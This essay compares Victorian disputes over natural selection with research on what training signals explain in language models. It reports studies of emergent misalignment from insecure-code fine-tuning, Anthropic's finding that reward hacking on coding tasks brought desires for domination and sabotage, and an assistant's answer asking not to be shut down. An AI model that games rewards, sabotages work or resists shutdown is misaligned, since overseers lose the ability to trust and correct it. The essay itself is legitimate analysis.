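The fine-tuning data contained only code, and the loss did not score opinions about enslaving humans. In Sober's terms, there was selection for insecure code and selection of general malice. Wallace would have called the malice a correlated trait, but with the classroom request, the model learned to write insecure code without the malice. The correlation therefore depends on what the insecure code implies about its author, which the model must have learned before the fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in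 GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models, which suggests that the starting model matters here too.

Some examples do not involve security holes. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to persona-garden-patch's bibliographic note *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, the main finding was that when Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also developed a desire for world domination and impulses to sabotage. If only the cheating was rewarded, the reward alone does not explain the desire for power.

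Inoculation prompting applies the classroom comparison to prevention. During training, developers add an instruction that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, and they leave it out when people use the model. *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026) reports that training on harmful code no longer makes a model malicious when the prompts explicitly request such code. The answers in the training data can stay the same, but the request means that a model writing harmful code is following an instruction rather than betraying the user.

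This is awkward for anyone who hopes to predict a model's character from a list of rewarded answers, but less so for the training-signal view, which can include the instruction in the signal. However, an instruction changes what a model learns only if the model already understands it. A network with random weights could not tell a request for a teaching example from any other text, so the same changed sentence would not protect it.

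### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains their procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on these numbers, which contain no reference to cats. The student sometimes becomes fond of cats anyway, and says so when asked about its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and a Qwen model. It appeared when the teacher and the student started from the same model.

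The two-weight network shows why the shared starting weights matter. Let its output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at 0. The input $(1, 1)$ stands for a request for numbers, and $(1, 0)$ stands for a question about cats. For the cat question, a higher output means more enthusiasm. Suppose we train a teacher on the cat question until it outputs 1. Its weights become $(1, 0)$, so its output for the request for numbers also becomes 1.

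A student now learns to copy the teacher's numbers and never sees the cat question. If it starts from $(0, 0)$, its weights move equally to $(0.5, 0.5)$, and its enthusiasm for cats rises from 0 to 0.5. If it starts from $(0, 2)$, its output on the numbers is too high, so its weights fall to $(-0.5, 1.5)$ and its enthusiasm drops from 0 to −0.5. Both students copy the numbers perfectly, but the same data raised the first student's enthusiasm for cats and lowered the second's.

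Something similar holds for larger networks. Suppose that the teacher's weights are $\theta_0 + a$, where $\theta_0$ is the shared start and $a$ is a small change. On any input, the teacher's output differs from that of the starting model by about $Ja$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student copies the teacher by gradient descent on half the squared error, its first step is $\eta J^{\top}Ja$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

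$$a \cdot \eta J^{\top}Ja = \eta\,\lVert Ja\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the inputs are about. This isn't guaranteed for a student that starts from different weights, because its outputs respond differently to weight changes and it has other differences from the teacher to correct.

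The argument covers only small changes to the weights. Giving a teacher its trait through an instruction doesn't change the weights, so the argument applies in that case only if the instruction affects the outputs roughly as a small weight change would.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. If the paper is right, subliminal learning is a less general danger than it first appeared. It would also be another example for the several-causes view, because the trait would depend on the fine-tuning method as well as on the data and the starting model. The paper concentrates on models whose weights are public because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

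The teacher's numbers did carry the trait in a form that people could not see, as a defender of the training signal can point out, and the student would not have changed without them. But they carried it only for a student with the right starting weights, so nobody could tell from the data alone what a student would learn.

### Characters from pretraining

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a more general account of what fine-tuning does. To predict text, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds write. Fine-tuning then brings out one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. Someone using a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

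The account explains some behaviour that no developer would have rewarded on purpose. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once promised staff that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Human shopkeepers in stories and conversations make such promises, and a character modelled on people might do the same.

It also explains emergent misalignment, if we treat each training example as evidence about which character is writing and update the odds by Bayes' rule. The behavioral selection model does the same for motives. Suppose pretraining leaves odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a helpful programmer over a malicious one. The helpful programmer leaves an unmentioned security hole in 1 answer in 100, by mistake, and the malicious programmer does so in 50 in 100. Each insecure example divides the odds by 50, so after two examples they are about 25 to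 1 in favour of the malicious programmer, and the model takes on that character's other traits too. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, both programmers would supply it equally often, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1.

These numbers are invented, and gradient descent does not literally update odds between characters. The account is also easy to apply after the fact, since one can imagine a character with almost any mixture of traits. It makes a risky prediction only when someone describes the character before seeing how the model generalises. Marks and colleagues recommend adding examples of admirable AI characters to the training data. Developers could test the account by pretraining two models that differ only in such examples, fine-tuning both on the same insecure code, and comparing how malicious they become.

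Subliminal learning fits the account less well. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same writing, so they should have learned many of the same characters. If a list of numbers evoked a cat-loving character in one model, we might expect it to do the same in another. But subliminal learning requires a shared starting model, which suggests that the trait passes through details of the weights instead of through a character that any model trained on that writing would have learned.

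### When "signal" covers all the data

A defender of the training signal can accept most of this and reply that pretraining also trains a model on a signal. Qwen learned its Python habit and the leaked answers by predicting text, and the malicious characters also came from pretraining. On this view, the experiments only show that an earlier signal can matter more than a later one.

Wallace's rule allowed the same reply, since it counted past usefulness as well as present. Pluralists could hardly object, because past selection is still selection. Likewise, the effects of earlier training don't count against the claim that training signals of some kind explain a model's behaviour.

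But the wider claim is much less useful for prediction. Someone who knew only that coin tosses decided the rewards could not have predicted that Qwen would write more Python. They would have needed to know what Qwen learned from its pretraining data, which its makers have not fully published. The narrower claim, that a fine-tuning reward explains the behaviour that follows, is often false, as the two OLMo copies with identical rewards show.

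Widening the signal to include earlier training also leaves some of the disagreement in place, because architecture, optimiser, the original random weights and chance remain on the pluralist's list of further causes. The coin tosses are a difficult case because they were both the reward and a source of chance. Saying that the signal explains why one of Mao and colleagues' runs reached 80 per cent while others barely improved only means that some answers happened to win more tosses, which is an explanation by chance. If chance counts as part of the signal, the training-signal view becomes as hard to refute as Wallace's rule was when he used correlation loosely.

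Subliminal learning suggests a fairer test of the wider claim. Researchers could pretrain two models with the same architecture, optimiser, data and data order, but different random starting weights. They could then give one model a trait and use it as a teacher, training copies of both original models on numbers it generates. If the trait passed equally well to both copies, the starting weights would not matter much and the wider claim would survive. If it passed only to the copy that shared the teacher's starting weights, the data could not explain the difference, because both copies would have seen the same data.

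## Whether to presume a use where none can be seen

Nobody will run experiments of this kind on most habits of trained systems or most markings of wild animals, so researchers have to decide what to presume about a trait with no visible use. Naturalists argued about this at the Linnean Society on 18 June 1896, after Wallace read his paper on utility, and continued in the letters pages of *Nature* all summer.

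### Pitcher plants and skin pigment

William Thiselton-Dyer, the director of the botanic gardens at Kew, told the meeting about a conversation with Darwin. They had been examining pitcher plants, whose species differ mainly in the appendages of their insect traps. Thiselton-Dyer remarked that it seemed hopeless to look for a use in these differences. Darwin disagreed, because many plant structures that hardly anyone could imagine being useful had turned out to be so, and because to assume that something has no explanation was "to shut the door to discovery".

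Thiselton-Dyer accepted both reasons but pointed out that they differ in kind. The first is an inference from past cases, so it bears on whether the appendages are useful. The second is advice about how to work, which could be good even if most of the appendages were useless.

The zoologist E. Ray Lankester agreed that naturalists should not adopt theories that discourage observation and experiment. But he thought that many of the characters that distinguish species probably had no use of their own. Darwin had collected cases of parts that vary together for no obvious reason. In some breeds of pigeon, feathered feet go with webbed toes. Hairless Chinese dogs have abnormal teeth, and white tomcats with blue eyes are deaf. Lankester reasoned that selection for an inconspicuous feature could spread a conspicuous but useless one along with it. Naturalists describing the species would then record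 the conspicuous feature and miss the one that selection had favored.

His main example was a medical hypothesis of the time. In 1813 the physician William Wells had told the Royal Society that people with dark skin were relatively immune to tropical fevers. Lankester suggested that the immunity might come from white blood cells that destroyed the germs of malaria, and that dark skin merely accompanied it. If so, dark skin could spread through a whole population without itself having helped anyone survive.

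Thiselton-Dyer doubted the facts. Kew had sent many men to Africa, and his staff believed that fair men stayed healthier there than dark ones, though he thought this was too little evidence for any conclusion. He added that if this explanation of the pigment failed, the pigment might still have some other use. Biologists now explain dark skin mainly as protection against strong ultraviolet light, so he was right about that. Lankester's example was therefore a poor one, but his general argument does not depend on it.

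The two men also disagreed about what such a case would prove. Thiselton-Dyer said that a fully established case would be a serious blow to Darwin's theory. Lankester replied that Darwin had never claimed that every specific character is useful, and that Wallace had agreed with him at the meeting. Wallace could easily agree because his rule made an exception for correlated traits, which made it less strict than the position Thiselton-Dyer took in defending him.

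Thiselton-Dyer also replied that when two features persistently go together, the whole combination is the specific character, and nobody is entitled to call part of it useless. He had seen a few snowdrops at Kew with unusually broad leaves and correspondingly broad flower segments. But if selection favoured the broad leaves, the broad flowers would spread too, and calling them part of a useful combination would not show that they did anything. This reply protects the rule about utility by weakening it, as Wallace did when he used "correlated" loosely.

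### Weldon's crabs

W. F. R. Weldon, a zoologist and former pupil of Lankester, objected instead that if dark skin and resistance to germs always occur together, it is illogical to call one the cause of survival and the other a mere accompaniment.

Weldon had a stake in this because of his own research on the shore crab, which *Describing our Whole Experience* (Pence 2011) sets out in detail. He measured the breadth of the front of the shell in many young and adult crabs and compared the two groups, allowing for the way crabs change shape as they grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that crabs with narrow fronts make up 50 per cent of the young and 60 per cent of the adults. If growth doesn't alter the proportion, narrow crabs have survived at one and a half times the rate of broad ones. Weldon maintained that a biologist could measure the importance of a variation in this way without knowing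 how it affected the death rate.

Lankester answered that such figures show only that a narrow front accompanies survival, and that some unnoticed feature that goes with narrow fronts might be saving the crabs. Weldon responded with David Hume's definition of a cause as something regularly followed by its effect. By that definition, every feature that always precedes survival is a cause of it. He also gave an example of how trying to pick one cause had held biologists back. For years they had argued over which of two substances in an amoeba makes it contract. Then Otto Bütschli considered both together and built a lifeless model that moved remarkably like an amoeba.

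Weldon was right that observation alone cannot separate two features that never occur apart. Likewise, nothing in the training data of the two-weight network with equal inputs could favour one weight over the other. But separating the two features may still reveal a difference between them. If a breeder produced crabs with narrow fronts and without the unnoticed feature, their survival would show which of the two had mattered. Even Bütschli made progress by building something and watching it move, which is closer to Lankester's method than to Weldon's.

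Weldon's collaborator, the statistician Karl Pearson, did not take his side either. Pearson thought it very unlikely that Weldon had found the true law of the crabs' growth, and said that even perfect figures would not show that the breadth of the front caused the deaths. Pence sees in Pearson's letter the distinction that Sober later drew between selection of a trait and selection for it.

By then Weldon had conceded that researchers should also try to find out how the breadth of the front affected survival. In 1897 and 1898 he experimented on crabs in silty water and concluded that a narrow front makes one part of the crab's filtering of water more efficient. This offered an explanation of how the breadth itself could affect survival, which the measurements alone had not. Philosophers still dispute whether natural selection causally explains adaptive change in populations, and Pence (2021),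 in *W.F.R. Weldon Changes His Mind*, argues that Weldon changed his mind about it.

### Spandrels

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin revived the idea of the useless accompaniment with an example from architecture. A dome set on four round arches leaves a tapering triangular space, which they called a spandrel, in each corner between the arches. The spaces are a by-product of the arches and the dome, but in St Mark's Basilica in Venice mosaics fill them so neatly that a visitor might suppose the architect had wanted them for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists seldom considered such by-products and, when one story about a trait's use failed, usually looked for another.

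In Lankester's hypothesis, dark skin is a spandrel. He also foresaw something like the mosaics. He expected that an accompanying feature would soon become useful or harmful as it grew, and that selection would then act on it. A trait can therefore have a use now that does not explain how it began.

Gould (1997) opened *Darwinian Fundamentalism* with Romanes's remark that Darwin's complaint about "steady misrepresentation" was the only bitter note in all of Darwin's books. Gould made the same complaint against a group he called ultra-Darwinists, among them the biologists John Maynard Smith and Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He admitted that Darwin's opinion should not settle a modern scientific question. His evidence against them was that many changes in DNA are neutral, that squids, flies and vertebrates build their different eyes with the help of the same gene, and that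 an impact from space probably killed the dinosaurs.

Only some of this bears on the dispute between Wallace and Romanes. The impact helps explain which groups of animals survived, but it does not show that any character of a surviving species is useless. The shared gene suggests that inherited ways of building a body limit what selection can produce. Gould also granted that eyes are for seeing and that only selection is known to build things that work so well. He quoted the geneticist Allen Orr, who wrote that biologists agree about traits with obvious signs of design but worry that many adaptive stories concern traits without such signs.

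Dennett answered that August in a letter to the New York Review of Books. He called strict adaptationism a caricature and said he had disowned it at length. He also accused Gould of misquoting him. Gould had quoted him as writing that adaptation plays a crucial role in the analysis of every biological event, but Dennett had written that adaptationist thinking does. He said that other factors, such as comets, could still be the main cause in a particular case. Gould's reply did not address the correction.

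The correction matters because a biologist can begin every analysis by asking what a trait is for and still often conclude that it is for nothing. But Dennett's defence does not cover everything he had written. Gould also quoted a passage in which Dennett made a large claim about what happened, namely that natural selection, understood as a mechanical procedure, best accounts for "the diversity of species" and all the other wonders of nature.

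### Three claims or one

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith separated the claims in 2001. Empirical adaptationism holds that natural selection is the most powerful cause in evolution. Methodological adaptationism holds that biologists learn most by testing explanations from selection first. Explanatory adaptationism holds that the fit between organisms and their surroundings is the big question in biology and that selection is the big answer. Darwin's two reasons about the pitcher plants are of the first two kinds.

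A person can consistently accept any of these and reject the rest. But Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, argues that the explanatory kind is the only real one, because the arguments for the others depend on it. Novick mainly criticizes Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober's version of the empirical claim. They proposed modeling a trait's evolution with selection as the only cause. They count selection as a sufficient explanation of the trait if adding the other causes would not significantly improve the model's predictions.

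Suppose a species lives in several partly separate groups and can reach an advantageous form only through intermediate forms that are worse than its present one. One small group passes through the intermediates by chance. Selection then improves the new form, and migrants spread it to the other groups. A model that includes only selection correctly predicts that the best available form wins, but it would predict the same for a single large population that had the form from the beginning. Selection explains why this form beat the other available forms, but the explanation of why it was available has to include chance. Novick concludes that anyone who calls selection sufficient here has already decided that why the form won matters more than why it was available.

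This point about the word "sufficient" is correct, and the same ambiguity affects claims that a training signal is sufficient to explain a model's behaviour. It is less clear that only one kind of adaptationism remains. Novick requires adaptationism to be bold enough to exclude its traditional rivals, and compares the argument to the "No True Scotsman" move, in which someone rules out counterexamples by tightening a definition. The narrower empirical claims remain under another name, and they are the ones that matter for the burden of proof, because someone can think adaptation is the most important subject in biology without knowing whether the appendage on a particular pitcher plant does anything.

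### What a failed search is worth

Darwin's inference from past successes can give a starting probability for such an appendage. Suppose it is 90 per cent that selection established the appendage for some use. Suppose also that a botanist who looks for a use will report one 60 per cent of the time if selection did establish it for a use, and 10 per cent of the time, by mistake, if it did not. The botanist looks and finds nothing. The chance of this was 40 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, so by Bayes' rule the odds become

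$$\frac{P(\text{selected}\mid\text{no use found})}{P(\text{not selected}\mid\text{no use found})} = \frac{0.4}{0.9}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 4$$

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80 per cent. A second independent failure lowers this to 64 per cent and a third to 44 per cent. After the third, someone who began nearly certain that the appendage was useful should think it slightly more likely to be useless.

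These numbers are invented, and real failures may count for much less. T. D. A. Cockerell gave a reason in *Specific Characters* (Cockerell, 1897), a letter supporting Wallace. Museum entomologists often found no differences between related species except in their markings or reproductive organs. Cockerell thought they missed the useful differences because these show only in living insects. He knew of a scale insect in Jamaica that never attacked orange trees, although its body was indistinguishable from that of a serious orange pest in California. Some birds that look almost identical as preserved skins are easy to tell apart by their song.

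If a search of dead specimens would find a real use only 15 per cent of the time, and would mistakenly find one where none exists at the same 10 per cent rate, three failed searches would lower the probability of a use only from 90 per cent to about 88. Romanes's count of kangaroo markings, which he made from a book, was probably a search of this kind.

Finding a use can be equally uninformative. With the botanist's original figures, it raises the probability that there is one from 90 per cent to about 98. But a naturalist who accepts any plausible story might report a use nine times out of ten whether or not there is one, and the probability then stays at 90 per cent. Wallace's suggestions about the pallor of cave salamanders have this problem, as does the habit that Gould and Lewontin complained of.

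The starting probability that a trait has a use also needs a justification. A high one is reasonable for an eye. For a slight difference in the shade of fur, it should come from a record of similar differences, including those for which people looked for a use and found none, but Wallace had no such record.

The calculation answers Thiselton-Dyer's worry about closing the door to discovery. After three failures, a fourth independent search would still have about a 32 per cent chance of reporting a use, and a reported use would be real about five times in six. The search is worth making if it takes little effort. A naturalist can therefore keep looking for a use when the evidence no longer supports believing in one, so Darwin's second reason doesn't depend on his first.

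### Taking a feature out of a network

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face the same choice. A network contains units called neurons that each compute one number from the numbers they receive. In networks that classify images, some neurons respond strongly to pictures of one class, such as dogs, and weakly to all the others. This property, called class selectivity, looks useful, and many researchers assumed it helped the network classify.

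Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested the assumption in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. They trained networks with an added loss term that discouraged neurons from becoming selective. Reducing selectivity often left accuracy on new images unchanged, and sometimes raised it. When they encouraged selectivity instead, accuracy fell.

A naturalist can only look for a use, whereas Leavitt and Morcos changed the feature and trained the network again. Suppose such an experiment would show a loss of accuracy 90 per cent of the time if the feature were useful, and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. One negative result would then lower our confidence that the feature is useful from 90 per cent to 50 per cent, nearly as much as the botanist's three failures did.

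The result does not rule out every use for selective neurons. A network that cannot rely on them may learn another method that works as well, just as a person can live with one kidney although both kidneys work. Selectivity might also have lowered the loss on the training images, which training reduces directly, without improving accuracy on new ones. The training signal could then still explain why selectivity appeared. The experiment does refute the assumption that good classification depends on highly selective neurons.

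Two findings from 2026 may tempt researchers to presume a use for individual neurons again. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

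These findings matter for anyone who wants to work out what a network is computing, because many researchers had thought that neurons mix unrelated concepts. But a neuron could respond reliably to one concept and still not be useful, if the rest of the network made little use of its output. The selective neurons in the image classifiers had roles that were easy to describe, yet the networks could do without much of that selectivity. Showing that a neuron is useful requires altering or removing it and measuring what gets worse.

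In another case the presumption of a use held up. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Angelica Chen, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied language models that learn by filling in missing words. These models use a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each word draws on each of the others. During training, some parts of the mechanism rather suddenly begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. When the researchers suppressed this pattern during training, the models became worse at grammar, which suggests that the pattern was useful and not just a by-product of learning to predict words.

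When the researchers suppressed the pattern only briefly and then let it develop, the finished model was better than one they had left alone. They concluded that the pattern competes with other useful things the model could be learning. So even a feature that a model needs can do some harm if it appears too early, and simply calling the feature "useful" would hide this.

Naomi Saphra, who worked on that study, had warned against judging features from the finished network alone. *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) compares researchers who explain a trained network without its training history to naturalists who explained animals without evolution. Both infer that a structure exists for the purpose it seems to suit, but a network's structure may be left over from an early stage of training or be a by-product of something else.

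The warning applies equally to anyone who declares a feature useless, because a feature of a network, like one of Wallace's characters, may have been useful only in the past. Even if removing a feature at the end of training makes no difference, the network may have needed it in the first hours to learn something that it now does in another way.

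## Which tests carry over to trained systems

Biologists tested Wallace's and Romanes's claims by altering animals, breeding them and comparing their genes. How many of these tests would work on neural networks depends on how closely training resembles natural selection.

### When selection follows the gradient

Under some simplifying assumptions, natural selection is a noisy form of gradient descent. Imagine an organism whose genome is a list of numbers $x$ and whose fitness is $F(x)$. It splits into an exact copy and a mutant, which differs by a small random change $m$, so the mutant's fitness differs by about $m\cdot\nabla F$. Only one of the two survives, and the fitter one has a slightly better chance. The mutant therefore survives with a probability of about

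$$\tfrac12 + k\,(m\cdot\nabla F)$$

where $k$ measures the strength of selection. If mutations in opposite directions are equally likely, the average change in one generation is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[m\left(\tfrac12 + k\,(m\cdot\nabla F)\right)\right] = k\sigma^2\,\nabla F$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of a mutation in each number. On average, then, the genome moves in the direction in which fitness rises fastest, much as gradient descent moves the weights in the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

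The result depends on several conditions:

- The fitness of a given genome never changes. In nature it changes with the climate and with what other organisms do.
- The genome is a fixed number of quantities that can vary continuously. DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters, and its length can change.
- Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction. If they favoured one direction, the term with $\tfrac12$ would not vanish, and the genome would move that way without any advantage. This is roughly what Darwin had in mind when he wrote of an unknown cause that acts persistently on every individual.
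- Only one mutation at a time competes with the parent form, and organisms do not exchange genes.

We can replace the last condition with its near opposite. If organisms exchange genes so freely that the whole population mixes, the average again follows the gradient. But a population that always mixes never splits into two species, so this version leaves out the split that Romanes thought natural selection could not explain.

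The biologist Steven Frank has described a more general resemblance. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes one step of change in any learning or evolving system as

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

Here $\theta$ can stand for the average traits of a population or the weights of one network. The force $f$ is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or weight, and the metric $M$ converts that force into movement. The bias $b$ covers changes from sources other than the direct force, such as momentum, an optimiser's tendency to keep going in the direction of its earlier steps. The noise $\xi$ averages zero and includes genetic drift and the random choice of training batches.

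In biology, the metric records how much traits vary and how far they vary together. Suppose that two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and that selection pushes on the first with a force of 0.1 but ignores the second. The averages then change by

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.1\\ 0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

The second trait is one of Wallace's correlated traits, and the metric gives its rate of change.

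In training, the optimiser supplies the metric. In the earlier example with the single input $(1, 2)$, the force on the second weight is twice the force on the first, so plain gradient descent moves the second weight twice as far. The rule that uses only signs in effect halves the scale for the second weight, so both weights move equally. The resulting model gives a different output for a new input than the one trained by gradient descent.

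Frank derives the formula from the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

Here $w$ is the number of offspring relative to the average, and $\Delta\theta$ is the difference between a parent and its offspring. Suppose half of a population of blacksmiths have an arm strength of 1 and half have 2, and they leave 0.8 and 1.2 times the average number of children, respectively. Selection raises the average strength by 0.1. If the parents' exercise also made every child 0.05 stronger than its parent, the second part would add 0.05. The equation can therefore include the inherited effects of use and disuse, although in nature these seem to be about zero.

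Wallace and Romanes could both have accepted this equation, because it does not give the size of any term. Frank calls the law a mathematical structure, "not an empirical hypothesis". So the shared form is no reason to expect the training signal to explain as much about a network as selection explains about an animal.

### How training differs from evolution

Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that survives passes on its useless genes along with its useful ones, so a useless variant can spread because it lies close to a good one on a chromosome. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope of the loss for each weight. Backpropagation, the standard method, finds all these slopes by working backwards through the computation once, whereas finding them by trial for a billion weights would take about a billion runs of the network. A weight that has no effect on the loss therefore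 doesn't move because its neighbour was useful. A useless behaviour can still spread alongside a useful one, though, because each weight affects the outputs for many inputs.

An ordinary training run also has no population. Kimura calculated the chance that one copy of a gene would replace all the others, but a network has only one value for each weight. The McDonald–Kreitman test has no direct counterpart either, since it compares differences between species with variation within them. Researchers can train many networks from different seeds, but those networks don't compete or interbreed.

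Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, describes a network's random starting weights as a kind of population that supplies a pool of variation. On this account, gradient descent strengthens the useful weights and weakens the rest without creating a new pool. Starting variation matters in some networks. If the model with output $abx$ starts with both weights at zero, both slopes are zero and it never learns. But the model with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ learns from $(0, 0)$, where it has no variation to select from, because gradient descent can give a weight a value that no part of the network had before.

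The most important difference for the tests is that many of the "other causes" in training are features of a single process, and nothing like climate alters the weights separately. In Frank's terms, the optimiser sets the metric and part of the bias, the architecture determines how the force depends on the weights, and the starting weights are where the process begins. Biologists can ask how often drift rather than selection established a difference between species, but we can't sensibly ask how often the optimiser rather than the loss changed a weight, because both took part in every step. We can only ask what would have happened with a different optimiser or loss.

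It is also debatable whether training should be compared with evolution or with learning. Evolution produces genes that build a brain, which then learns during the animal's life. Gradient descent on one network is arguably more like that learning, while engineers' trials of new architectures are more like evolution.

### Running history again

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and gave them the same food, and his group regularly froze samples. After about 31,500 generations one population began to feed on citrate, which had been in every flask from the start. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski thawed old samples and let them evolve again. They reported in 2008 that samples from the first 15,000 generations never produced citrate-feeders, but some later samples did. An earlier mutation had apparently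 made the ability easier to evolve. Selection favoured citrate-feeding in all twelve populations, so it cannot by itself explain why only one acquired it.

Researchers can rerun training with a different random seed. Tom McCoy, who later led the experiments with ciphers, did this in 2020 with Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the initial random weights of a small added layer differed. On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. But on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply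 the second, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

The signal was the same in every run, so chance made the difference. The ordinary questions evidently did little to penalise a model for ignoring word order. This does not mean that chance affects everything a model does. In 2025 the PolyPythias project released 45 new training runs of small language models, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes. Training followed a highly consistent course across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. This fits the BERT result if seeds matter mainly for behaviour that the training data leaves open.

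Reruns measure how much chance matters while everything else stays the same. If all the runs agree, we don't need chance to explain the behaviour, but the agreement could be due to the data, the architecture or anything else the runs share. A few reruns can also miss rare outcomes. If a behaviour appears in none of ten runs, its true rate could still be 26 per cent, since the chance of missing it every time would be $0.74^{10}$, or about 0.05.

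The largest PolyPythias models had 410 million weights, far fewer than the largest commercial chatbots. A company that spends a large part of its computing budget on one pretraining run can rarely do ten. It can more easily repeat only the fine-tuning from a saved copy of the model, much as Lenski's group restarted evolution from frozen bacteria. But repeating the fine-tuning cannot show how a different start to pretraining would have changed the model.

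### Changing one cause at a time

John Endler published an experiment in 1980 in which guppies bred in artificial ponds. Some ponds had a dangerous predator and others did not, and the gravel was either fine or coarse. In ponds with a predator, the males' spots came to match the gravel, with small spots over fine gravel and large ones over coarse. In ponds without one, the spots came to differ in size from the gravel, which made the males more conspicuous. Since the other conditions were similar, Endler could attribute the differences to predators and gravel without knowing the history of any wild population.

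Networks suit this kind of test even better than guppies do, because researchers can copy a network exactly. One such test compared two OLMo models that trained on identical answers and rewards. A comparison like this can show that a particular cause made a difference in a particular setting, as the Victorian standard for a true cause required.

Changing only one thing is sometimes hard, however. Networks with different architectures usually have different numbers of weights, so they cannot start from the same initial weights. Two optimisers may also work best with different step sizes. If researchers use one step size for both, they may handicap one of them, but if they tune each separately, they change two things at once. At the largest scale, each comparison of pretraining methods requires at least one additional expensive run. Outsiders usually cannot make these comparisons because companies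 keep their data, rewards and intermediate copies of their models private.

### Taking selection away

Biologists can nearly eliminate natural selection in the laboratory by keeping many separate lines of worms or flies and choosing each generation's parents at random, instead of letting the fittest leave the most young. Harmful mutations then accumulate, and fertility usually declines. The decline shows how much selection had been doing just to keep the animals as they were. The neutral theory gives biologists a mathematical baseline for what to expect without selection.

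Without the training signal, a model's weights barely change, so the natural baseline for a fine-tuned model is the same model before fine-tuning. The first thing to check about any habit is whether the model already had it, and comparing the two versions is an easy way to find out. But companies often release only the finished model.

Random rewards are a more demanding baseline because the model is still updated, but without information about which answers are right. They helped Qwen far more than other models, so a baseline has to use the same starting model as the training it is meant to explain.

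Pretraining has no equally useful baseline, because comparing the trained model with a network with random weights shows only that pretraining taught the model to write.

### Tracing a behaviour to examples

Geneticists can sometimes trace a visible character to a single mutation. In 2016 a group led from the University of Liverpool found that the black form of the peppered moth, which became common in sooty industrial Britain, comes from a piece of DNA that inserted itself into the gene *cortex*. They estimated that the insertion happened around 1819.

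Training leaves better records than evolution does, since a developer can log which examples the program used at each step. A small step of gradient descent on an example $z$ changes the loss on some later question $q$ by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_q\cdot\nabla\ell_z$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from $z$ makes the model better at $q$. Adding up these effects over the whole run gives an estimate of how much $z$ contributed.

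In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method, called influence functions, to find which training passages had most affected particular answers from language models with up to 52 billion weights. In one of these answers, an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. The most influential passages for the largest model included science fiction about AI, while those for a much smaller model mostly just shared words with the answer. This is good evidence that larger models draw on more abstract similarities, but the method relies on approximations. Checking the result directly would require removing the passages and training the model again, which is too expensive for a large model.

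Even a perfect removal test can mislead when several examples teach the same thing. Suppose a network learns a fact from two identical sentences. It still learns the fact if either one is removed, so each appears to have contributed nothing, but it doesn't if both are removed. To detect this, a researcher would have to test groups of examples, and the number of possible groups is enormous. Outsiders also need access to the training data, which Juzek and Ward did not have when they looked for the origin of "delve".

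### Why a cause may have no share

Romanes wrote that on Darwin's view evidence must decide "whether, or how far," other causes had co-operated with selection. Asking "how far" assumes that there is an amount to find, and so does using such tests to calculate what percentage of a behaviour each cause explains.

Suppose that a reward raises the rate of flattering answers from 10 to 80 per cent in base model A and has no effect in base model B:

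| Base model | Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% |
| B | 10% | 10% |

In model A, the reward adds 70 points. With the reward in place, using A instead of B also adds 70 points. If we credit each cause with its full effect, we have explained 140 points of a 70-point rise. We could assign 35 points to each, but that split would be a convention, not a discovery about the models.

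A statistician might instead use analysis of variance, which divides the variation among many cases between the causes. Suppose that developers apply the reward to half of the models of each type. The reward's share of the variation then depends on how common each type is:

| Models of type A | Due to the reward | Due to the base model | Due to the combination |
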